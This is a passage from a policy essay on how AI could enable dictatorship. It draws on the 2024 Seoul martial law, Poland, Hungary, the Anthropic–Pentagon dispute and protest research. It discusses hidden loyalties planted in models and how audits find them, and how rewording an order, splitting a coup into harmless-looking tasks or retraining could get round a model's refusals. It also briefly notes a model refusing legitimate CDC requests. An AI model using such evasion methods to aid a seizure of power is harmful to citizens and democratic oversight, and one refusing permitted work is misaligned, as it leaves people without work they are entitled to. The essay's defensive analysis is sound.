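Six cases cannot show how often oversight fails. Sania and colleagues chose systems with enough public evidence to study, and they looked for features that enable abuse, leaving those that prevent it for later research. Amsterdam also cancelled only a pilot that few people depended on, which is easier than withdrawing a system that an army is using in a war. Still, the pattern is worrying for anyone relying on lawful channels, because an AI dictatorship would depend on the systems that have been hardest to control through those channels.

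The law may sometimes allow a government to use AI against protesters. Ball imagines American agencies buying commercial data to identify protest organisers, using AI-run fake accounts to join their messaging groups, and loading the organisers' faces into recognition systems before the protest begins. He thinks a government could at least argue in court that existing law allows all of this. It might lose, but a ruling two years later would come too late to protect the protest.

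### Six hours in Seoul

The South Korean president Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law late on 3 December 2024, during a long dispute with the opposition parties that controlled parliament. He accused them of paralysing the state with budget cuts and impeachments. His attempt failed overnight and is the best recent example of a legislature stopping a seizure of power. The times below are approximate.

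| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10:27 p.m. | Yoon declares martial law on live television. |
| 11:00 p.m. | A military decree bans all political activity, including parliament's, and puts the media under army control. Police close the gates of the National Assembly, reopen them to lawmakers for a short time, then close them again. Some lawmakers climb the fence. |
| 11:50 p.m. | Helicopters begin landing special forces in the grounds, as crowds gather outside. |
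| 12:30 a.m. | Soldiers break windows and enter the main building. Parliamentary staff block the corridors with furniture. |
| 1:00 a.m. | All 190 lawmakers present, out of 300, vote to end martial law. The constitution obliges the president to comply. |
| After 1:00 a.m. | Soldiers start to leave the building. |
| 4:30 a.m. | Yoon announces that he will lift martial law, and his Cabinet approves. |

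Lawmakers had about two and a half hours to assemble a majority, and several people in uniform helped give them that time. An officer who controlled the airspace over Seoul delayed the helicopters for around 40 minutes because nobody would tell him what they were for. Kwak Jong-keun, the head of the special forces, testified that Yoon phoned and told him to break down the doors and drag people out, which his troops did not do. Cho Sung-hyun, a colonel from the capital's defence command, said he received a similar order and told reinforcements to wait on the far side of a bridge. Hong Jang-won, the deputy director of the intelligence service, said he ignored a request to help find politicians on an arrest list. The Constitutional Court later found that parliament had been able to vote in time because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly.

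Automation could have removed most of these delays. A computer set up to clear military flights on the president's authority would have done so without checking their purpose. Software can already locate politicians through their phones without a deputy director's help. Robots at the gates could have recognised lawmakers' faces and kept them out, and robots inside could have carried them from the chamber. A system built to refuse unlawful orders might have behaved better than the soldiers, some of whom smashed their way in. But it would have needed to recognise within minutes that the president's formal declaration was unlawful, even though he had called a Cabinet meeting to make it look proper.

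That meeting was not a serious check, since several of the 11 ministers Yoon summoned later testified that he simply informed them of his decision, according to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea’s Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). Some officials did not hesitate. Courts have since found that the justice minister, Park Sung-jae, called in the official responsible for travel bans and asked about space in the prisons, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court slashes ex-justice minister's sentence to 9 years* (2026). Officials also discussed cutting off water and electricity to news outlets critical of the government. KSL's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister* reports that the Supreme Court left standing a finding that the prime minister, Han Duck-soo, took part in those discussions. Yoon still needed people to carry out these plans,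 and he ran out of time before he found out how many would.

Martial law ended partly because soldiers hesitated, but also because lawmakers reacted fast, the constitution gave them a clear power to end it, and 18 members of Yoon's own party joined the vote. Those 18 could not have voted, however, if soldiers had kept them out of the chamber.

The courts then needed people to enforce their orders. Parliament impeached Yoon on 14 December, a week after his party boycotted a first attempt. When investigators went to his residence with an arrest warrant in early January 2025, the Presidential Security Service turned them away with barricades, according to The Korea Herald's *Supreme Court upholds Yoon’s 7-year sentence for obstructing arrest*. The Straits Times' *Top court upholds South Korean ex-president Yoon’s 7-year jail sentence* also mentions barbed wire and drills in forming human chains.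 The investigators arrested him on 15 January because most of the guards no longer tried to stop them. Machines loyal to Yoon would not have feared prison or losing a pension.

The Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025, and his opponent Lee Jae Myung won the election that June. The criminal trials continue two years after Yoon declared martial law. He received a life sentence in February 2026 for leading an insurrection. He has appealed, prosecutors want the death penalty, and a ruling is due on 26 January 2027 (UA.News, *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol appeals life sentence*). His seven-year sentence for obstructing his arrest and related offences is final. On 4 December 2026 an appeals court gave him 23 years, down from 30, for sending drones into North Korea to provoke a crisis that would justify martial law (The Korea Times, *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year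 term over NK drone incursion charges*, 2026).

Korea JoongAng Daily's *Two years after martial law, 75 have been indicted* reports 43 cases in all and prison terms of nine to 18 years for five senior commanders. These sentences may make future generals more cautious. The article also reports a November 2026 Supreme Court ruling that martial law was plainly unconstitutional but that prosecutors must prove each defendant's intent. That requirement properly protects the accused, but it would be hard to apply to a coup in which software had done the commanders' work.

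### Voting out a dominant party in Poland and Hungary

South Korea stopped a sudden seizure of power. In Poland and Hungary, voters removed parties that had spent years weakening the courts and turning public broadcasters into party mouthpieces.

Poland's Law and Justice party lost its majority in October 2023 after eight years in government. It won the most votes of any party, about 35%, but three opposition groups together took 248 of the 460 seats, on a turnout of 74%. The party had access to Pegasus, a powerful spyware program that Israel's NSO Group sells to governments. Researchers found that someone had used it to break into the phone of Krzysztof Brejza while he was running the main opposition campaign for the 2019 election. State television broadcast doctored versions of his messages, and his side lost, but the opposition still won in 2023. People have to choose Pegasus's targets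 and read what it collects, so it was practical only for watching a few important people, whereas AI could let a government read the messages of every local campaigner.

The new prime minister, Donald Tusk, led a coalition without the three-fifths majority needed to override the president, Andrzej Duda, an ally of the old government who blocked the coalition's plans to repair the courts. Within days of taking office, Tusk's ministers replaced the managers of public television without going through the media council that Law and Justice had created, and even some critics of the old broadcaster doubted that this was legal. Karol Nawrocki, whom Law and Justice supported, won the presidency in June 2025 and has continued to veto the government's bills. Much of what Law and Justice did to the courts remains in place three years after voters ended its dominance.

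Hungary's opposition competed on less fair terms and won a much bigger victory in April 2026. ODIHR's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026), by the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, describes an unequal contest in which the ruling party, Viktor Orbán's Fidesz, blurred the line between itself and the state. But the observers found that voters had a genuine choice, candidates could campaign freely and officials ran the election professionally. Fidesz had designed an electoral system that magnifies the winner's lead, and this time the system gave Péter Magyar's Tisza party 71% of the seats for about 53% of the party-list vote.

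Magyar has used that majority quickly. In July parliament adopted a constitutional amendment that ended the term of President Tamás Sulyok, an Orbán appointee who had refused to resign. The amendment also makes Constitutional Court judges retire at 70, which affects Orbán's allies, according to The Straits Times' *Hungary's Orban-allied president signs law change ending his term in office* (2026). The government also suspended the news service of public television and radio and closed an office that Orbán's opponents saw as a tool for intimidating critics, according to ABC News' *Hungary's president signs a constitutional amendment ending his term* (2026).

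Critics say this is no way to restore the rule of law. *Magyar Péternek a jog csak a politika szolgálóleánya* (2026), an article in Magyar Nemzet, a newspaper close to Fidesz, objects that a new eight-year limit for prime ministers counts terms back to 1990 and so excludes only Orbán. It adds that a 12-year limit for members of parliament will bar half of the current Fidesz group from standing in 2030 and nobody from Tisza. Any recently founded party would escape such a limit, but that does not answer the complaint about retroactive rules. Infostart's *A Fidesz a bíróságra ment a parlamenti képviselők mandátumának időkorlátja miatt* (2026) reported that Fidesz took the 12-year limit to the European Court of Human Rights in November.

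Magyar says he is giving Hungarians back what Orbán took, and in December 2026 he announced the start of work on a new constitution. Leaving Orbán's appointees in place could have stalled his reforms, but removing them by rewriting the constitution sets a precedent for his successors. The risk would be greater with AI. If Orbán had built an automated system for watching his critics, Magyar would have inherited it along with the ministries, and Hungarians would have depended on him to switch it off.

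### How late is too late?

These cases support the view that lawful channels are enough if people use them early. South Korea's parliament voted before the army had secured the building, and Yoon's plan failed. Acting early is also safer, since arguing against a contract for police robots doesn't put a legislator's life at risk, as climbing a fence past soldiers may.

There is also good evidence for the opposing view, that these channels fail once the executive controls enforcement. In Myanmar in February 2021, soldiers detained the country's leaders and confined newly elected lawmakers to their lodgings on the morning parliament was due to meet, so no vote took place. Peru offers a closer comparison, because two of its presidents tried to close Congress. Alberto Fujimori did so in April 1992 with the army's support, which left Congress no way to enforce a vote against him, and he stayed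 in power until 2000. When Pedro Castillo tried in December 2022, the army and police refused to support him, Congress removed him within hours, and the police arrested him. Fujimori was also much more popular than Castillo, so the army's choice was not the only difference between the two cases.

The two views are compatible if "early" means before the ruler has secure control over enforcement, however long he has been in office. Orbán's opponents could still remove him after 16 years because election officials counted the votes honestly and the police would have obeyed his successor. In Myanmar, the same remedy was already too late on the first morning of the coup. Under an AI dictatorship, a lawful decision would be too late once the ruler could enforce his orders without relying on people who might refuse.

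That moment might be hard to notice. When Yoon declared martial law on live television, every South Korean lawmaker knew where to go and what to vote on. A government that automated its police over ten years would give no such signal, and each purchase might have a sensible reason, such as a shortage of recruits. Opponents who treated every purchase as preparation for a coup would often be wrong and could halt useful government work. They might also give a president an excuse to seize power. Yoon cited the opposition's budget cuts and impeachments to justify martial law.

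No election, legislature or court has yet had to stop a government with an automated army or police force. Governments in South Korea, Poland and Hungary still relied on people to enforce their orders, so these cases show what lawful channels can achieve under present conditions. They are much weaker evidence about a state where machines would carry out a president's order to clear the legislature.

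## Which safeguards would keep democratic remedies working?

In Seoul in December 2024, hesitant officers helped give parliament time to vote. Most of the safeguards that researchers propose, few of which are law, would provide a similar check on a ruler once machines had replaced such people. Some would give legislators, judges and journalists proof of what the ruler was doing, and others would stop the machines from carrying out the ruler's orders.

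| Safeguard | Failure it would prevent | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal limits on government AI | A ruler uses AI in ways that no legislature approved. | Partly law. The EU's AI Act restricts some uses but exempts national security. |
| Independent audits for hidden loyalties | Systems that appear to serve the state secretly obey someone else. | Some developers audit their own models voluntarily. Compulsory outside audits of military AI are a proposal. |
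| Several competing suppliers | One compromised company controls every automated force. | Governments often buy from several companies. A rule that armies must do so is a proposal. |
| Records that legislatures and courts can inspect | Nobody can prove what the government did. | Courts and legislatures can already demand many documents. Special logs for military AI are a proposal. |
| Capable AI for legislators, judges and journalists | The executive outwits the bodies that should check it. | Voluntary, through ordinary purchases. Guaranteed access is a proposal. |
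| AI that refuses unlawful orders | Machines obey orders that soldiers or police might have refused. | Some developers train for this voluntarily. A legal duty is a proposal. |
| Suppliers that refuse some uses | A government turns a company's AI on its own citizens. | Voluntary, through contracts. |

### Rules, audits and rival suppliers

Forethought wants no single person to control enough military AI to seize a state. An army could give each junior officer a small group of machines, so that a general would need many officers to cooperate before moving a large force. Or it could require several senior officials to approve any order to a large force, and let a court veto such orders. Both arrangements would recreate the kind of obstacles that slowed Yoon. They would also slow an army fighting a foreign enemy, so honest generals would have a reason to ask for exceptions.

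A more tentative idea in the same report is to ban fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, leaving human soldiers to respond to any uprising. A machine would need to interpret very little law to follow this rule. But robots can block a doorway or carry a lawmaker out of a building without firing, so the ban would also have to cover arrests and crowd control.

The experiment with planted loyalties suggested that auditors looking for hidden loyalties need access to more than the finished model. Forethought cites another experiment, from 2025, in which teams that could inspect a model's training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. It therefore wants auditors to see the training data, the code and the history of changes to the code. Developers would also compute a digital fingerprint of the finished model and store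 copies in several places. The fingerprint would no longer match if anyone altered the model, so an inspector could check that the system running in a ministry was the one that had passed the audit. This protects against secret tampering, but a ruler strong enough to replace the model openly could ignore the fingerprint.

If an army bought its AI systems from several companies, a hidden loyalty in one company's systems would affect only part of the army, and one company's systems could monitor another's. This protection would disappear if all the suppliers had used the same company's AI to build their products, because the products might all have inherited the same fault.

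Forethought also proposes that AI developers and governments keep records of who uses powerful AI and for what. Representatives of every major party would see the sensitive parts, and the public would see a redacted version. Systems could alert outsiders if someone asked for help with a coup. Legislators would need capable AI of their own to use these records, since no committee could read the logs of a million AI workers. Forethought recommends sharing AI for strategic advice as widely as possible, but at first limiting hacking tools to people who secure critical systems.

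Engineers could build some protections into the systems themselves. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, by Barez, Friend and colleagues, proposes research on three kinds. Differential privacy adds random noise to results so that they reveal very little about any one person. Better methods of explaining a model's decisions would let a court see whether the model had relied on, say, ethnicity. Tools for citizens would make automated recognition less reliable. The paper acknowledges that noise makes models less accurate, that officials can disclose the flattering parts of an explanation and withhold the rest, and that tools for citizens can lead to an arms race. Differential privacy suits a health ministry counting patients much better than a police force looking for a particular dissident, because noise that hid the dissident would defeat the purpose of the search, and a government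 that wanted to find him would leave it switched off.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments use only AI agents that refuse illegal orders and won't use illegal means to carry out legal ones. The paper defines an AI agent as an AI that can do anything on a computer that a human expert can. It calls an agent without these legal limits an "AI henchman", which would obey the law only when breaking it might get its boss into trouble.

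Human officials have other reasons to obey the law, including the fear of prison. O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate the difference with a prison warden who punishes a rude prisoner by forging a doctor's note to stop his medicine. The prisoner loses his eyesight. In the United States he could sue the warden, and the state would probably pay. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the law doesn't treat the agent as a person, the medical staff believed the note, and some states are immune from such claims. The proposal would give AI agents legal duties without the rights of a legal person. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, identifies this as the proposal's central innovation.

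Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), which summarises a meeting of more than forty scholars, defends training AI to follow the law even though laws can be unjust. It argues that laws passed by a democracy have more legitimacy than moral rules chosen by a company. Laws are also written down, and courts can settle disputes about what they mean. The participants disagreed about how well lawsuits would restrain private users of AI, but few disputed that the threat of liability would deter a government's AI agents less than it deters human officials.

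A simpler safeguard would be to keep AI agents out of government. O'Keefe and colleagues don't rule this out, but note that citizens would miss out on better public services and that officials may need AI to supervise private companies' AI. A government might also drop the ban as soon as a rival country gained an advantage from automation.

Some developers already instruct their models to obey the law. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, goes further and tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. But it covers the models Anthropic offers to the general public and allows for specialised models that don't fully fit it, which an army is more likely than most customers to want.

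### Which law, and who interprets it?

An AI agent that had to obey every law might be useless, because people break minor rules constantly and some laws conflict. O'Keefe and colleagues would start with core parts of constitutional and criminal law but leave the exact list open. A short list might work best for preventing a coup, because a rule that nobody may stop parliament from meeting is easier to apply in a crisis than the whole law of emergency powers.

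An AI agent required to follow the law still needs a way to interpret it. If the agent relied on its own reading, it might reach an eccentric conclusion and act on it across an entire government. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would rule, leaving out any chance of bribed judges or a presidential pardon. But many rules that bind a government never reach a court. American presidents can also issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, and the paper leaves open whether Congress could require agents to disregard them. If the agents had to follow these interpretations, a president could get them to treat an order as lawful by declaring it so.

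Giving courts the last word is also dangerous, because a single judge could then redirect every government machine in the country. The paper suggests having panels of randomly chosen judges hear such disputes first. Even a fast panel might need more time than South Korea's lawmakers had. Designers could program machines to do nothing until the panel ruled, but doing nothing can help the wrong side. When a crowd stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, legislators needed the police to act at once.

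A ruler might also change the law first. On 23 March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act by 444 votes to 94, after police had arrested many Communist deputies. The act let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, even laws that departed from the constitution. O'Keefe and colleagues expect AI agents to keep track of changes in the law, but an agent that only did that would have obeyed the cabinet from then on. It could have refused only if its designers had also told it to check whether parliament had voted freely.

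Designers could make some rules harder to change, for example by requiring a court and the opposition to approve any update, but this would protect bad arrangements as well as good ones. When Hungary's new parliament amended the constitution to remove Orbán's president, AI systems bound to the old text might have kept protecting the president. Their designers would have had to decide in advance whether Magyar was restoring democracy or damaging it, and Hungarians disagree about that.

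### An order to detain legislators

Suppose a president learns that parliament will vote the next day to remove him, and he orders the arrest of the 40 lawmakers whose votes will decide the outcome. The country's constitution, like South Korea's, forbids arresting lawmakers during a session without parliament's consent, unless they are caught committing a crime.

| Stage | Human police | Obedient automated force | Law-following automated force |
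|---|---|---|---|
| The order arrives | The police chief may obey, stall or ask for written authority. | The operation starts at once. | The system finds that parliament has not consented, and refuses. |
| Finding the 40 | Hundreds of officers learn of the plan, and one may warn the lawmakers. | Phone and camera data locate them within minutes, and no officer hears of it. | The search never starts. If the designers provided for it, the system alerts parliament and a court. |
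| At the door | Officers may hesitate in front of a crowd. | The machines carry out the arrests. | No machines come. |
| Afterwards | Officers who obeyed may stand trial. | Only the president and a few aides can stand trial. | The president needs another force. |

Human police are an unreliable protection, since many forces have arrested politicians on request. The law-following force does better here only because the order is plainly illegal. A more careful president would have a friendly prosecutor announce that the police had caught the 40 lawmakers plotting with a foreign power. An officer who found one of them asleep at home would have some reason to doubt this, but a machine that took its facts from government databases might not. It would then treat the arrests as lawful and make them. Refusing unlawful orders therefore depends on accurate information as well as good legal reasoning,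 and a ruler often controls the information.

The president could instead send human loyalists against parliament. The armed robots would refuse to join them, but might not stop them unless instructed to protect parliament. Most people would hesitate to let armed robots decide when parliament needs protection from the president.

### How reliable would refusal have to be?

People differ in whether they refuse an order, while copies of one AI model tend to behave alike. If 100 police officers each had an independent 5% chance of refusing an order, the chance of at least one refusal would be over 99%. One refusal might not stop the operation, but it could be enough to warn the targets.

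A refusal rate that sounds high could still be far too low for an army that replaced the officers with robots all running the same model. If the model refused such orders 95% of the time, and each attempt were independent, a ruler who kept rewording the order would have about a 64% chance of success within 20 attempts. The first wording that worked might then work on every robot. Real attempts would not be independent, so these figures are only an illustration.

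Forethought recommends that several independent groups try to trick models into helping with a coup in many different situations, and that developers publish how well the models follow their rules. The tests should also include lawful orders, because an army would soon replace a model that refused them. Plotters could split a coup into innocent-looking tasks, such as drawing up a duty roster or mapping a building. No single conversation would reveal the plan, so Forethought also wants people to review patterns of use over time. It says that a single wrong response could be catastrophic in the military, and that armies should not deploy these systems until they are far more robust than those of 2025.

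Further training can remove a model's refusals, so a ruler with a copy of the model might not need to trick it into helping. Developers' technical staff often retrain models for legitimate reasons. Forethought proposes dividing this work among teams so that nobody could remove the refusals alone, and applying the same controls to a company's most senior executives.

### When a supplier refuses

A company can also refuse to let a government use its AI for certain purposes, as Anthropic did in 2026 with the US defence department, which the administration calls the Department of War. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's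 terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, as Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used its model.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a risk to the military's supply chain, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

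Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. In early March Hegseth formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two statutes, so the dispute went to two courts.

| Court and date | Law at issue | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Federal district court in San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | The First and Fifth Amendments, and a procurement statute that defines supply-chain risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary" | For Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin found unlawful retaliation for criticism, a lack of due process and no valid basis for the designation. |
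| Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., 25 September 2026 | A 2018 statute that covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product | For the government, by two votes to one. The department may remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in the department's work. |

Judge Lin had written records to work from in the San Francisco case. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, and it later abandoned most of the memorandum's risk assessment. The department's messages showed that it had kept negotiating with the company it called a threat. If officials had made these decisions by talking to an AI adviser that kept no logs, the judge would have had much less evidence.

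The majority in Washington held that Anthropic "manipulated" Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions, but said the statute depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the statute did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. The government's appeal in the San Francisco case was still pending in October 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

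The department objected that a private company should not decide how an elected government defends the country. Voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic, and another company might refuse for worse reasons. In September 2022 Elon Musk, who held no elected office, declined to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on Russia's fleet. Armies also need equipment that works when they use it. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US public-health agency, the CDC, until Anthropic and its partners dealt with the problem.

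These are good reasons to keep companies from controlling a weapon after they have sold it, but weaker reasons to punish a company for stating its terms before a sale. Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026) reported that when Judge Lin first blocked the ban in March, she wrote that the department "could just stop using Claude". Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised the same concerns.

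The existence of those other suppliers answers much of the democratic objection, but it also makes one company's refusal a poor defence against an AI dictatorship, because a ruler can buy from another company. Anthropic's refusal did alert the public and Congress to what the department wanted while they could still object. A law against mass surveillance with AI would do more, since it would bind every supplier and be passed by elected representatives. It would also close a gap in law-following AI, which would assist with mass surveillance if it were legal.

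Forethought favoured limits in contracts partly because a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms on its own. That proved correct in this dispute, but the government could still replace the supplier and try to ruin it. In August 2025 Anthropic had announced an agreement to provide Claude to all three branches of government through a purchasing agency. Because that agency belongs to the executive, Congress and the courts would be safer with their own contracts.

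The Washington ruling may also discourage companies from training AI to refuse unlawful orders. If training a model to decline certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the motive, the department could exclude a supplier whose model declined an order the department considered lawful. A company that trains its model to refuse illegal orders therefore risks losing its largest customer to a competitor whose model obeys them. Congress could prevent this by requiring government AI to refuse unlawful orders.

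## Can mass resistance succeed against automated repression?

When lawful remedies and technical safeguards have failed, large numbers of citizens can still refuse to cooperate with the government. Political scientists call this civil resistance. Unarmed people pressure a ruler through marches, strikes, boycotts and other actions, some of them illegal.

Researchers at Sweden's V-Dem Institute studied 96 episodes of democratic backsliding between 1900 and 2019 and found that nearly 70% ended in authoritarian rule, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025). Other studies found that most countries that broke down in this way, especially in the past 30 years, later reversed course. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth argues in *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements* (2025) that mass movements were the main way out. But those movements faced rulers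 who depended on people, so their record may be a poor guide to what would happen under an AI dictatorship.

### How unarmed movements win

According to Chenoweth, a movement wins by getting enough of the people a ruler depends on, including business owners and those who run state media, to stop cooperating. In October 2000, after Slobodan Milošević tried to steal an election in Serbia, his police received an order to fire on the crowd in Belgrade and pretended not to hear it. Activists listening on stolen walkie-talkies heard the order, saw that nobody obeyed, and realised they had won.

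A large and varied movement is more likely to produce such refusals. If the crowd includes people of every class, region and party, many police officers will have a relative or neighbour in it. Business owners may also change sides when a conflict starts to cost them money. Many white business owners in South Africa came to support the anti-apartheid movement after strikes, boycotts and foreign sanctions.

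Chenoweth also argues that state violence against people who plainly don't deserve it can turn the public against the government, and that movements do better when they vary their methods. For example, workers who stay at home for three days can shut down much of the economy while facing less danger than they would on a march.

### What the record shows

Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared more than 100 nonviolent campaigns with more than 200 violent ones between 1900 and 2006. They included only campaigns with the largest aims, such as overthrowing a government, expelling an occupier or winning independence. Researchers generally count a campaign as successful if it achieved such an aim within a year of its peak, and if the campaign was the reason (Chenoweth 2020, *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*).

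| Period | Nonviolent campaigns that succeeded | Violent campaigns that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 1900–2006, original study | 53% | 26% |
| 1900–2019, updated data | 51% | 26% |
| 2010–2019 only | Under 34% | 8% |

The figures for the original study come from Wikiwand's *Erica Chenoweth*, and the others come from Chenoweth's 2020 article. The updated data cover 565 campaigns that had ended by 2019. A further 16% of the nonviolent campaigns and 12% of the violent ones achieved limited success. The definition of success doesn't cover what happened afterwards. Egypt's 2011 uprising meets it because President Hosni Mubarak fell, even though the army took power again two years later.

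The study also led to the "3.5% rule", the claim that no government has survived once 3.5% of its population took part in a campaign's largest event. In South Korea that would be about 1.8 million people. Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, calls it a tendency rather than a law. Most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5%, and Bahrain's uprising of 2011–14 failed despite drawing more than 6%. The forces defending Bahrain's monarchy are about as close as past cases come to a force of machines, because few of the men had family among the protesters. The protesters were mostly Shia, while the security forces were overwhelmingly Sunni and included many recruits from abroad, and Saudi Arabia sent troops to help.

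The size of a protest matters partly because it indicates how many other people agree with the protesters. Chenoweth compares visible participation to the tip of an iceberg, in a passage reproduced by the Commons Library, an online collection for campaigners. Surveillance could make crowd size misleading. If fear of cameras keeps people at home, the crowd shrinks even though nobody has changed their mind, and soldiers may conclude that the movement is weak.

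According to the encyclopedia article *3.5% rule*, the researcher Alexei Anisin says the dataset leaves out some failed nonviolent uprisings and some successful violent revolutions. He also says it overlooks unarmed violence with sticks, stones and burning cars, which has been pivotal in some revolutions. Chenoweth, for example, describes Ukraine's 2014 uprising as a people-power movement, although some protesters threw petrol bombs at the police. About 40% of the campaigns that Chenoweth counts as nonviolent had a violent fringe. Chenoweth and Christopher Wiley Shay have since added cases and corrected errors, and the gap between nonviolent and violent campaigns has remained.

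People may also take up arms mainly where peaceful protest is hopeless, which would make violence look less effective than it is. Chenoweth replies that nonviolent campaigns still do better after allowing for the type of regime, its army's strength and how harshly it responds. A more important problem for AI is that campaigns enter the dataset only after they have grown large, so a protest that surveillance prevents from forming isn't counted as a failure. The recorded success rates could hold steady even as more and more movements were stopped before they were large enough to be included.

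### Why success has become rarer

The success rate for nonviolent campaigns peaked at about 65% in the 1990s. *Updating nonviolent campaigns*, which introduced a corrected version of the dataset running to 2013, dates the decline from 2001. The Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab*, the Harvard group where Chenoweth works, reports that about 90% of mass movements demanding democracy since 2010 have failed. That is hard to reconcile with a success rate of around a third. The 90% figure covers only movements for democracy and may include the years after 2019, but these differences may not explain the whole gap. The exact rate is therefore uncertain, though all the sources agree that it has fallen.

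Chenoweth's explanation has changed. In the 2020 article, Chenoweth mainly blamed the movements. Campaigns in the 1990s drew an average of 2.7% of the population at their peak, but those since 2010 drew only 1.3%. The recent campaigns relied heavily on demonstrations and neglected strikes. Social media let them gather large crowds within days, before they had built an organisation that could negotiate or keep the campaign going. More than half also had violent fringes, up from about a third in earlier decades, and this violence gave governments an excuse for harsher repression.

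By 2025 Chenoweth put more weight on what governments had learned. Armed revolts have become less successful too, and so have campaigns for ordinary reforms such as higher wages or environmental protection. Movements' own mistakes are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the lecture, Chenoweth describes rulers copying one another's methods:

- They keep soldiers loyal with indoctrination, payments and purges, and split the security forces so that one unit's defection does not spread.
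- They flood the public with propaganda and shut down the internet when it suits them.
- They jail a few carefully chosen people instead of firing on crowds.
- They stir up divisions within movements and between social groups.

Chenoweth thinks AI mainly helps with the last three. The methods for preventing defection are mostly old and rely on people, so they can fail. An automated force would be a far bigger change than any of them.

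### What surveillance does to protest

The most careful evidence on AI and protest comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), a study of China that combined records of nearly three million government purchases with news reports of 9,267 episodes of local unrest between 2014 and 2020. The episodes ranged from demonstrations to public demands and threats of boycotts. The researchers identified 7,837 Chinese companies that made facial-recognition AI and the contracts those companies won from police and other public-security agencies.

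Unrest led the authorities to buy more of this technology, mostly in the following quarter. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much something usually varies, purchases then rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Local security agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras.

It was harder to establish whether the technology reduced unrest. Places with more unrest bought more AI, so a simple comparison might have suggested that AI caused protests. To avoid this problem, the researchers predicted when a place was likely to see unrest, using 18 weather measurements, such as rain, thunder and visibility, and whether unrest was occurring elsewhere in China that day. They then checked whether the same conditions favourable to unrest produced less of it where the police already had more facial-recognition AI.

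Where the police's stock of AI was one standard deviation larger, the weather's effect on protests was about a quarter smaller. Where the authorities had bought both AI and cameras, the reduction was at least half. Cameras alone made no detectable difference. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no detectable difference either, which suggests that police use of AI, rather than some general advantage of modern, well-run places, explains the reduction.

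Police departments also hired fewer officers in the year after buying the technology, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. Software was therefore starting to replace patrol officers, who might one day have to decide whether to fire on a crowd. The purchases strengthened the industry too. Within two years of winning their first contract in a place with recent unrest, companies had produced about 49% more software, some of it for ordinary customers, and such contracts tripled their chances of starting to export. Beraja and colleagues call this cycle, in which repression funds innovation that aids further repression, an "AI-tocracy".

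The evidence that AI reduces unrest is good but not conclusive. The estimated reduction of a quarter has a wide margin of error and narrowly misses statistical significance in the simplest version of the test. Although the weather is random, the amount of AI in each place is not, so other differences between places could explain some of the reduction. News reports may also miss unrest in a censored country, though the researchers found similar results for more and less sensitive events. They do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. They also studied local episodes, which the police can often contain by identifying a few dozen people, so the findings may not apply to a national uprising.

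AI-powered surveillance is spreading. In an opinion piece for Global Voices, Khalid Bencherif reports a March 2026 study by the Institute of Development Studies and the African Digital Rights Network. The study found that 11 African governments had together spent more than $2 billion on this technology, including over $470 million by Nigeria. Governments usually say the cameras are for fighting crime, but the researchers found little evidence that they reduce it. The cameras are concentrated where opposition parties organise and where people have protested before.

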